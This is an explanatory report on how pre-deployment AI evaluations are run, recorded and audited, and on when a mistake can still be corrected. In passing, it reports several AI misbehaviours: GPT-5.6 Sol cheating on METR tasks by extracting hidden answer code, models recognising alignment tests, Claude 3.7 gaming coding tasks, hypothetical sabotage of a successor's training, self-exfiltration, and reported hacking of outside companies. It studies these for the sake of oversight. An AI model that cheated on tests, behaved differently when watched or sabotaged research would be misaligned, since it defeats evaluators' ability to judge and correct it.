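# Reconstructing and Contesting Pre-Deployment Evaluations of AI Systems

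## What does a pre-deployment evaluation consist of, and what can a later audit do with it?

A pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI system, and the judgement based on those tests, before the developer releases the system or uses it internally. Evaluators check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and whether it stays within what its users asked for. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to deploy the system and with which safeguards. Companies usually publish a summary of the results in a system card or model report.

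In a later audit, someone else examines that evaluation after the developer has made its decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A later auditor depends on what the evaluators kept. Sometimes that is enough to expose a mistake in time to act on it, but in other cases the evaluation was the last chance to catch it.

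### Who does the evaluating

The developer runs most pre-deployment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models from the summer of 2026, lists eighteen capability evaluations that the company ran itself in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and a smaller number of tests by outside bodies. Outside evaluators take part by invitation or agreement, often at short notice. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model.

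METR (2026), another nonprofit, measures how long a software task a model can complete. Apollo Research studies how models behave under oversight. Forkast reported that Apollo found remarks about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, and in 43% of samples from a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and it worries them because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

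Two government bodies also test models before release: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Both bodies work through agreements with the companies, so their tests normally start with the developer's consent. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, UK AISI has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the institute access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

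### One evaluation, from claim to decision

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because OpenAI, METR and SecureBio each published an account of testing it. The steps below largely follow the order in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union.

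An evaluation starts from a claim about what the model can or cannot do. OpenAI takes its claims from its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that defines levels of dangerous capability, the top two being "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Alongside expert probing and earlier laboratory studies, OpenAI tests for this by relying on the hypothesis that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit skill. If so, a model that can troubleshoot lab protocols as well as experts do may remove the obstacle. OpenAI makes this large inference on its own, but the hypothesis is public, so a biologist who thinks the obstacle lies elsewhere can dispute it without seeing the test results.

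The next choice is which version of the model to test, with which tools and safeguards. This choice can decide the result. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both the model it meant to launch and a "railfree" version, which has no filters around it and has not learned to refuse. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the railfree version set a new high score and the launch candidate refused outright, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio saw several checkpoints and published results for one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate". That careful wording is justified because, without an identifier that ties the tested weights to the released ones, an outsider has only the developer's word that they match.

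The next part of an evaluation is the tasks the model is given. For the High level in biology, OpenAI used four sets of questions. SecureBio supplied one, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped build another. The public gets a description of each set and the number of questions in it. Owners often keep the questions themselves private, with good reason, since a model trained on them will score higher than its abilities justify. But a later auditor can't judge the quality of the questions unless the owner shares them.

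Elicitation means using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out the most a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to document what they changed in each round, why, and what difference it made. Published accounts usually give much less detail. OpenAI states that it tried a variety of methods and warns that its results are a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might have drawn out more. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on elicitation but kept control of its own method. Its best configuration scored 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test, while OpenAI's run of SecureBio's virology questions scored 55.5%. The small gap may come from the question set, the tools, the checkpoint or chance, and an auditor would need records of the runs to determine which.

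Seemingly clerical choices in running the tests may affect the results. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, because it had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own infrastructure. To check whether the six missing challenges were the hard ones, an auditor needs the item-level record, meaning the result of each attempt. The number of attempts also matters. UK AISI let the model try a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network ten times, and it succeeded seven times; GPT-5.5 had succeeded twice. Each attempt produces a transcript of prompts, outputs and tool calls. These transcripts are the most detailed record of the evaluation, and they stay with whoever ran the test or hosted the model.

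Grading can change a result more than any of this. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same agent set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Because it published all three with the rule behind each, a reader who disagrees with the grading can see how a different rule changes the estimate.

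After grading, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold. For the biology tests, OpenAI set its thresholds from the performance of human experts:

| Test (number of questions) | Threshold and where it comes from | Best score in the GPT-5.6 family |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350) | 31%, from 36 virologists | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108) | 54%, from 19 PhD scientists | 43.5% |
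| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80%, from the experts' consensus answers | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4%, from 12 PhD experts | 48.0% |

The treatment of refusals in the third row can decide whether a model passes. The older GPT-5.4 scored 65% on that test without the adjustment and 83.8% with it, and the threshold is 80%. OpenAI calls all these thresholds "indicative", and the card gives no rule for how many a model must pass. Three of the four results were above the threshold, two of them on tests that OpenAI suspects are saturated (too easy by now to tell strong models apart), and the company concluded that it should treat the models as High as a precaution. This record is fairly complete, because an auditor can see both the scores and that OpenAI relied on judgement to reach its conclusion from them.

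The report comes next, and its author decides what to include. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on what access and resources they had and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. The text can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the figure for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 98.6% in the draft for journalists and later became 99.99%. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. That may be true,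 but it doesn't explain the changes after publication, and an auditor has to know which version people relied on.

The deployment decision comes last. OpenAI treated all three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, added safeguards and released them. Outsiders supplied findings but had no vote. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, lists how results inform decisions among the things the public should be able to see, and this step is often the hardest to trace. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's case for High rather than Critical relied on an open-ended test in which the model kept up vulnerability research for days and gained partial control over some hardened software, but never produced a complete working exploit. Another expert might have given the partial successes more weight. METR judged that the model did not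 reach Critical in AI self-improvement. It had set aside its own measurement as unreliable and relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so reconstructing METR's test in full would not reveal the reason for its judgment.

### Internal use, hosted release and release of the weights

"Deployment" can refer to three different events, and an evaluation that comes before one of them may come after another. Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone, including its own staff. Internal use often begins without an announcement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could already share incidents from its monitoring of internal deployments. The evaluation therefore preceded the public release but came too late to inform the decision to begin internal use, which was the relevant decision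 for any harm that could arise inside the company.

In a hosted release, users reach the model through the developer's servers and never hold a copy. The release decision tends to come in stages. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, and general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the US government had requested the initial restriction. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after the limited release began. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on the same test refuse over 90%. Such a finding can still matter after a limited release, because the developer can tighten the filters, narrow access or switch the model off.

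When a developer publishes a model's weights, all of this happens at once. Anyone can then copy the model, pass it on, and run it without the developer's filters. An auditor can therefore learn little about the released model from an evaluation of the filtered, hosted version.

### What an auditor may want

An auditor may want to reconstruct the evaluation, which means establishing from the surviving evidence what the evaluators tested, how, with what result, and how the result led to the decision. Replaying the evaluation requires more, because the auditor must run the same test again on the same model under the same conditions. Contesting it means disputing its conclusion and obtaining a reasoned answer or a changed decision. Reversing the decision means withdrawing or restricting the system and undoing what its deployment has caused. One of these can easily be possible without another,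 although people tend to speak of "auditability" as if they came together.

An outsider can use the published account of SecureBio's DNA-screening task to reconstruct, to a fair degree, what the evaluators asked for and how the two versions of the model responded. But an outsider cannot replay the test unless OpenAI provides the same railfree version again, because the launch candidate refuses the task. Replay is demanding even for evaluators with good access. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, described consistent practices for reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

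Outsiders can replay some of the evaluations of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public weights, but they have no formal way to contest the results. Anyone with the hardware can run a public benchmark on the same weights and compare the result with DeepSeek's figure. However, Staufer and colleagues gave the R1 report zero for review, the category that includes outside checks, contact information and avenues for corrections. A critic who gets a different number can publish it, and DeepSeek is free to ignore it.

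COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is an older case of contest without reversal, from outside the frontier laboratories. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, which is a different standard of fairness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand. The critics got a reasoned answer, but courts had already used the scores on defendants, and no answer could by itself undo that.

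An auditor also doesn't need to achieve these aims in order. ProPublica contested COMPAS without replaying the developer's original tests. OpenAI could tighten the biology filters on GPT-5.6 Sol based only on SecureBio's 66% figure, without anyone first reconstructing how it had concluded that the old filters were sufficient.

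## When is the evaluation the last chance to correct a mistake?

SecureBio's finding about the biology filters was useful to OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the company's own servers. It would have been far less useful if OpenAI had published the weights.

A mistake in an evaluation can escape correction in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. Lost evidence means that nobody can still establish what the evaluators did or found, because they never recorded it, someone deleted the record, or nobody can produce it. An irreversible effect is a consequence of deployment that remains even when everybody agrees that the evaluation was wrong.

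| | Someone can still stop or undo the effects | The effects are irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence survives | GPT-5.6 Sol's weak biology safeguards: SecureBio had the refusal rates, and OpenAI controlled the service | DeepSeek's R1: anyone can test the released weights again, but nobody can recall them |
| The evidence is lost | A hospital that never logged when its doctors overruled a diagnostic model: it can switch the model off but can't tell whether it should | A model that helped to train its successor, at a developer that kept no record of what the model contributed |

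*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), a paper on the evidence organisations need to govern the AI they use, describes two hypothetical hospitals that run the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised rollout and logs every disagreement between model and clinician. The second let clinicians use it wherever they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. If someone later asks whether the model made diagnoses worse, the second hospital can't reconstruct the comparison needed to answer, even if it wants to help.

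DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so people can keep testing the model as long as copies circulate, whereas a hosted model may become permanently unavailable once its developer retires it. Publishing the weights therefore preserves part of the evidence needed to check an evaluation, but it also means the developer can't withdraw or correct every copy if the evaluation missed a problem.

### How much each kind of deployment leaves to correct

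In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models and so has little reason to exaggerate the point.

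After releasing a model's weights, a developer no longer has the control that most of its usual responses to a mistake require. It can't see who runs the model or for what purpose. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only where users choose to install it. The refusals it trained into the model remain in the weights, but a skilled user can remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training) on as few as ten unrelated examples broke state-of-the-art methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. One capable team can do this and share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights, and to set a lower threshold than for a hosted model. If a developer learns only after release that the risk is unacceptable, the response has to come from others,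 such as DNA suppliers, who might adopt stricter screening.

An audit can still be useful when a release can't be undone. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier mainly from well-resourced actors, and a warning may reach defenders before the harm spreads. An irreversible release also adds little risk if equally capable models are already available. And a developer can postpone the irreversible step. By the developer's own account in the framework, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, broader access and a hosted service followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. This sequence makes sense because outsiders can look for mistakes while the company can still act on them.

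When a developer uses a model internally, the risky step may come before the evaluation. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before public release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before its release. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and a model with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considers testing before public release likely to be necessary, but not sufficient.

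METR also compares how easily a developer can reverse each step. Taking a model off a public service ends the risk from outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use. Neither undoes what people have already done with the model. Training is harder to reverse, because someone may steal the weights even if the company never runs the model again. The company could delete the weights, but then nobody could replay the evaluation. For theft, the last good time to correct an underestimate is therefore before training, when the developer has no finished model to test and must rely on a forecast of its capabilities.

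Developers have the most room to correct a mistake after release when the model is a hosted service, because they can withdraw it. But withdrawal stops only future use, and can't undo a user's discovery of a vulnerability with the model's help or retrieve a laboratory protocol the user has copied. An audit whose findings are available in the second week of a limited release can therefore prevent more harm than the same audit a year later.

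It is harder to say whether a mistake can still be corrected once a model has helped to build its successor. Suppose that a company uses model A to write training code, generate data and grade answers for model B, and that a later audit finds that the evaluation of A missed a tendency to sabotage such work. Withdrawing A would not remove its influence on B. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on handling the first AI systems with human-expert abilities, warns that if a company relies on misaligned models (models whose aims differ from those their developers intended) for its safety research, they may sabotage it "in ways we fail to notice or unwind". The company could retrain B without A's contributions, which would be expensive, but only if it knows which code, data and grades came from A. Without a log of these, the effect on B may be permanent.

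### What an audit can still save: an illustration

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers are invented and say nothing about any real system.

Harm avoided by an audit = p × d × s × L

Here p is the chance that the evaluation was wrong, d is the chance that the auditor finds the mistake, s is the share of the harm that can still be avoided at that point, and L is the total harm if nobody corrects the mistake. Suppose p is 0.1 and L is 100, so the expected harm without an audit is 10. Suppose also that d is 0.6 with good records and 0.2 with poor ones.

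| When the audit takes place | s | Harm avoided, good records | Harm avoided, poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| After release, hosted service | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| After release, published weights | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Better records increase the harm avoided by 3.2 units for the hosted service but only 0.4 for the published weights. Good records can also matter more than early timing. A later audit of a hosted service with good records avoids 4.8 units of harm, while an audit before the decision with poor records avoids 2. There can also be a trade-off between speed and thoroughness. If a quick audit of the hosted service had a 0.4 chance of finding the mistake and reported while 80% of the harm was avoidable, it would save 3.2 units. A thorough audit with a 0.6 chance that reported when only half the harm was avoidable would save 3.

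The model leaves out a lot, most importantly the lessons for the next system. Suppose the developer would otherwise reuse a faulty test, and the test would wrongly clear an equally dangerous successor. An audit of the published system, with good records, then saves 0.6 on that system and up to 6 on the successor, because the developer hasn't released the successor yet. The 6 is an upper limit because it assumes that the same fault would do the same damage twice and that the developer acts on the finding. Still, the example suggests that the best reason to keep good records of an open-weight evaluation may be to avoid repeating its mistakes in the next release.

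The formula also leaves out accountability. People harmed by a system may want to know whether the developer ignored a warning, and a court or regulator may need to know, even if the answer prevents no further harm. Nor does the formula count the harm done when an audit raises a false alarm and holds back a useful system. Finally, it assumes that someone acts on every mistake the audit finds. Whether anyone does depends on procedure and, before release, on whether objectors get any time to respond.

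The formula also treats p and d as unrelated, which is wrong in one important case. If a model passed its tests only because it recognised them and behaved well, the transcripts contain the same good behaviour, so an auditor with complete records may repeat the original evaluator's mistake.

### Attempts that nobody can repeat

Developers can apply lessons from one AI system to the next only if they survive to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that with the most dangerous AI they may not. *AGI Ruin*, his "List of Lethalities" from June 2022, contends that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A try is critical when the system is capable enough that a failure would kill everyone. Yudkowsky grants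 that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. But they can't correct a sufficiently catastrophic error afterwards, and he thinks most of the danger comes from this. With unlimited retries, he thinks, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas hold up.

Several items on the list give reasons why the earlier lessons may not carry over. A developer can't test alignment by running a lethally capable system and seeing whether people die. It has to test at a safer level of capability and hope that the result holds at a more dangerous one. Some problems may not appear at the safer level. Yudkowsky's example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned to its operators. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, then about half of the others will first appear in systems that may already be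 deceiving their testers. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise.

In 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument with examples from engineering and war, and suggested calling the problem irretrievability. One example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which could receive software updates so that engineers could correct mistakes they discovered after launch. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the mistake with another update. A developer that relies on patches and a shutdown command could face a similar problem if a failure affects either of them.

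The Mars Observer is closer to the problem of testing. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had reproduced those conditions exactly. His third example is the French defence against Germany in 1940. France could recover from losing many skirmishes, but it couldn't retry the campaign if it lost. The evaluation had produced a warning in this case, since some French war games before the war had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them.

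### Do survivable failures teach enough?

Several of Yudkowsky's critics accept that some attempts are critical but disagree with him about how much developers can learn beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, was hopeful partly because AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers clumsy attempts to study. He also thought that commercial pressure might help, since nobody can sell a system for running the power grid if it keeps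 doing unsafe things.

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) discusses what makes an attempt critical. In a loose sense, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if it contains poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely, so a try can be critical even when failure is improbable. For AI, Carlsmith ties the idea to the first point at which systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes between a single system that could do this alone, a group that would have to coordinate, and many systems that each seek power separately within a short or a long period. The single-system case may never arise if enough power stays outside any one system, and he thinks people should work towards that. Coordinated or simultaneous failures look harder to rule out.

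The tests in a system card examine one model at a time, but the dangerous property may belong to a group of models from several companies. Carlsmith also notes that people may not know when a first critical try is happening, and that passing one doesn't rule out another later with a more powerful system.

He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time. His example is the moon landing, which worked because engineers could learn enough under lower stakes in conditions that were similar enough. He thinks the core of the worry is whether this is possible with AI. That question is separate from whether failure would be final.

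In his rejoinder, Yudkowsky concedes most of this and argues instead over the word "enough". He denies ever saying that developers should work from pure theory. He argued in 2026 that safe tests differ from dangerous operation because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would return a billion, even if their character never changes, because the temptation is different and they can tell.

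Such comparisons settle little either way. NASA understood the physics of both the moon landing and the Mars Observer mission and rehearsed both under lower stakes, but only the moon landing succeeded. AI evaluators have one advantage, which is that they can test the same model the company will release on thousands of realistic tasks, while nobody could give a probe eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. But a model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which a probe can't do. Neither the analogies nor the replies to them measure how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones.

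### Can a developer catch misalignment in time?

Anthropic's essay suggests that developers can manage without settling that question. It compares its strategy to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer audits a model during fine-tuning with several different methods, such as adversarial testing and inspecting the model's internal workings. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Monitoring after release gives the developer further chances to catch problems. The central hypothesis is that some known technique could reveal dangerous misalignment before it causes unrecoverable harm, "perhaps, but not necessarily, before deployment".

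On this view, the evaluation before release is one safeguard among several, and a mistake in it is tolerable if monitoring catches the problem soon enough. As some evidence for this, Anthropic reports that tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model gaming coding tasks, and that changes to the training partly fixed this. The essay also reports essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a case that every method missed would not have been reported.

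Several methods together give much more protection if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six methods misses a misaligned model half the time. If the failures are independent, all six miss it in about 1.6% of cases. If all six fail for the same reason, for instance because the model recognises every test, they all miss it in 50% of cases. Anthropic proposes to check this by having researchers build a deliberately misaligned model that tries to get past all the bumpers. If the researchers succeed, the bumpers need work, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

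A developer who keeps retraining a model until the warning disappears may be selecting for a model that evades the test. According to the essay, it is plausible that excellent versions of all its methods could keep working through thousands of rounds of retraining, while two or three methods might fail after a handful. An auditor can't judge whether the methods still worked without knowing how many rounds came before the final, clean result.

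Anthropic and Yudkowsky are also partly talking about different systems. Anthropic's essay covers models at roughly the level of human experts and predicts that its two main assumptions will start to fail once models reason far better than people do. The hope is that earlier models will by then be able to do much of the safety research. Developers would still face the critical try, but the bumpers are meant to give them better tools for it, provided that the models supplying those tools are trustworthy.

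### One judgement at the gate, or many

Srivastava and Sah object to treating any evaluation as final. They argue that evidence becomes less reliable even when the model stays the same, because users, tools and surroundings change. They sketch confidence in a decision after time t as Conf₀ × e^(−λt), where Conf₀ is the initial confidence and λ is the rate of decay. If confidence starts at 0.95 and the decision requires 0.80, the evidence expires after about three and a half months when λ is 0.05 a month, and after about seventeen months when λ is 0.01. These values are also invented, and Srivastava and Sah stress that the curve is only illustrative and that real decay often comes in jumps.

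Testing on a fixed timetable can miss important changes to a system. Tse and colleagues prefer that a developer retest the affected parts whenever it materially changes the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), extend the point to the tests themselves, which stop measuring what they used to once developers and models adapt to them. They propose periodic independent reviews and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone revalidates it. They also cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after deployment is underdeveloped compared with testing before it. Without that monitoring, evaluators have little basis for knowing whether the earlier tests were predictive.

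Renewal is a sensible way to handle ageing evidence, but only if someone can act on a bad result. One of Srivastava and Sah's conditions for governing a system is the ability to disable it or roll it back. A hosted model can meet that condition, but once weights are published, the developer can't disable or roll back every copy, so a failed renewal serves only as a warning.

### What each side has to show

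Anyone who calls an evaluation the last chance to correct a mistake has to identify the effect that nobody could reverse and explain why the tests might miss its cause. When a developer publishes a model's weights, publication is clearly the irreversible step. For a hosted model, they also have to show that the harm would come faster than the developer could respond, or would disable the means of responding, as the faulty update did on Viking 1.

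People who expect to learn enough from earlier failures need evidence that the lessons apply to stronger models. Before testing a stronger model, a developer could record what its work on weaker ones predicts, then publish how every prediction turned out, including the wrong ones. Repeated errors would count heavily against relying on lessons from weaker models, though even a good record wouldn't prove that the next prediction will hold at a dangerous level of capability.

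Defenders of the bumpers view have to show that, after the first detectable sign of a problem, a company has enough time to notice it, agree on what it has seen and act before the harm becomes unrecoverable. With internal use, the relevant period starts when the first employees get access. Advocates of renewed assurance have to name the person who can withdraw the system when a renewal fails, but no one can withdraw published weights.

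## Which records let an auditor reconstruct an evaluation?

In the invented figures above, good records tripled the chance that an auditor would find a mistake, from 0.2 to 0.6. Which records are good depends on the auditor's question. For example, a dated record of the threshold shows when the developer chose it, which a log of every prompt does not, but it doesn't show whether the tasks worked.

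### Nine records and the questions they answer

| Record | Question it answers | What an auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint identity | Which weights did the evaluators test? | Whether the developer released the same model |
| Prompts, tools and settings | How hard did the evaluators try to bring out the ability? | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak attempt |
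| Task versions | Which questions and test environments did the model face? | Whether a task was broken, or changed between two models |
| Transcripts | What did the model do in each attempt? | Whether it solved the task, cheated, refused or crashed |
| Item-level scores | Which attempts succeeded? | Whether the successes cluster in one kind of task |
| Grader decisions | Who or what scored each attempt, and by which rule? | Whether another reasonable rule would change the result |
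| Discarded runs | What did the evaluators leave out, and why? | Whether the exclusions favoured one result |
| Threshold, with its date | Which result would have led to safeguards or a delay? | Whether someone moved the threshold after seeing the scores |
| Reasons for the decision | How did the developer get from the results to its choice? | Whether the results made any difference |

To identify a checkpoint, an auditor needs a version number that the developer never reuses, or a fingerprint calculated from the weights. A product name isn't enough, because a company may update a model and keep the name, and one model can appear under several names. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a project that gathers published test results into one database, reports that the same model appeared under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Filters and standing instructions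 are separate from the weights, so the auditor needs a record of those too. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay on companies that use AI in their decisions, recommends a record of the "system in force": the build, its instructions, the key settings and the approval of any material change.

The record of prompts and tools matters most when a test finds nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failure would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts, if each prompt would catch the dangerous model once in a thousand tries and the acceptable one half as often. But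 if the campaign would succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, even five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than that single failure. An auditor can estimate such rates only by knowing what the testers tried.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a report must preserve as much detail as later claims will need, because an average can make quite different situations indistinguishable. Suppose two models each succeed in half of 300 attempts, ten on each of 30 tasks. The first solves 15 tasks every time and never solves the rest. The second solves every task half the time, so an attacker who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed at any given one.

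Reynolds focuses on the step from results to decisions. Companies often combine several sound studies that don't connect. One study might test a model on legal questions, while another tests lawyer-reviewed memos from a product built on that model. Both concern legal work, but the first doesn't support the second. A safety decision can have a similar gap between a test of the model alone and a claim about the filtered service. The auditor therefore needs the developer's written reason for each step, as well as the results it connects.

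To interpret a count of runs, an auditor needs to know which runs it includes. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside companies, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), of the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter of 10 August 2026 that the company had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up letter, the office asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate for all of Anthropic's testing or only for a part that the company chose.

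### Zero dangerous successes in 300 attempts

An invented example shows how much these records can change a result. A developer reports 0 dangerous successes in 300 attempts. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

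The bound for 300 attempts is about 1.0%. Kaur calculates that evaluators need 299 clean attempts to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% harm rate, so this evaluation meets the requirement by one attempt.

The auditor then gets the item-level scores and finds that the evaluators ran 30 tasks ten times each. The task records show that six tasks were broken throughout, perhaps because the server the model was supposed to attack never started. The model could not have succeeded at those tasks, so 60 of the 300 attempts carry no information. The bound is 1.2% on the remaining 240.

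The ten repeats of each task cause a bigger problem. If the model either always solves a task or never does, the nine attempts after the first add no information. That leaves only 24 observations, and the bound rises to 11.7%.

| What the auditor counts | Observations | Upper bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Attempts at working tasks | 240 | 1.2% | 9.0% |
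| One result per working task | 24 | 11.7% | 78.6% |

The last row also bounds a slightly different quantity, the share of tasks of this kind that the model can do, whereas the other two rows bound the share of attempts that succeed.

The truth probably lies between the last two rows, but the scores can't show where, because all 240 could be zero whether the repeats were independent or identical. The transcripts help more. Ten attempts that took different routes and failed at different points are closer to independent, while ten that stopped at the same error are closer to a single attempt. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 attempts count as about 44 independent attempts, and the bound is 6.6%. The auditor would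 have to get the correlation from another source, such as a similar model that sometimes succeeded.

The count of zero successes also depends on the grader's decisions. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event that evaluators count, so a stricter judge who flags borderline cases will find a higher rate in the same model. Suppose the original grader counted only complete, working attacks, but the auditor thinks three partial ones were dangerous enough to count. Three successes in 240 independent attempts give an upper bound of about 3.2%. If the developer had committed to a bound below 2%, the auditor's rule would reverse the result, and so would counting one result per task.

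### How METR's treatment of cheating changed its result

Leaving out the broken tasks in the example does little harm, because the server failures don't depend on the model. Leaving out runs because of something the model did is harder to justify. METR faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its three estimates of the time horizon (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differ only in how it treated the cheating attempts.

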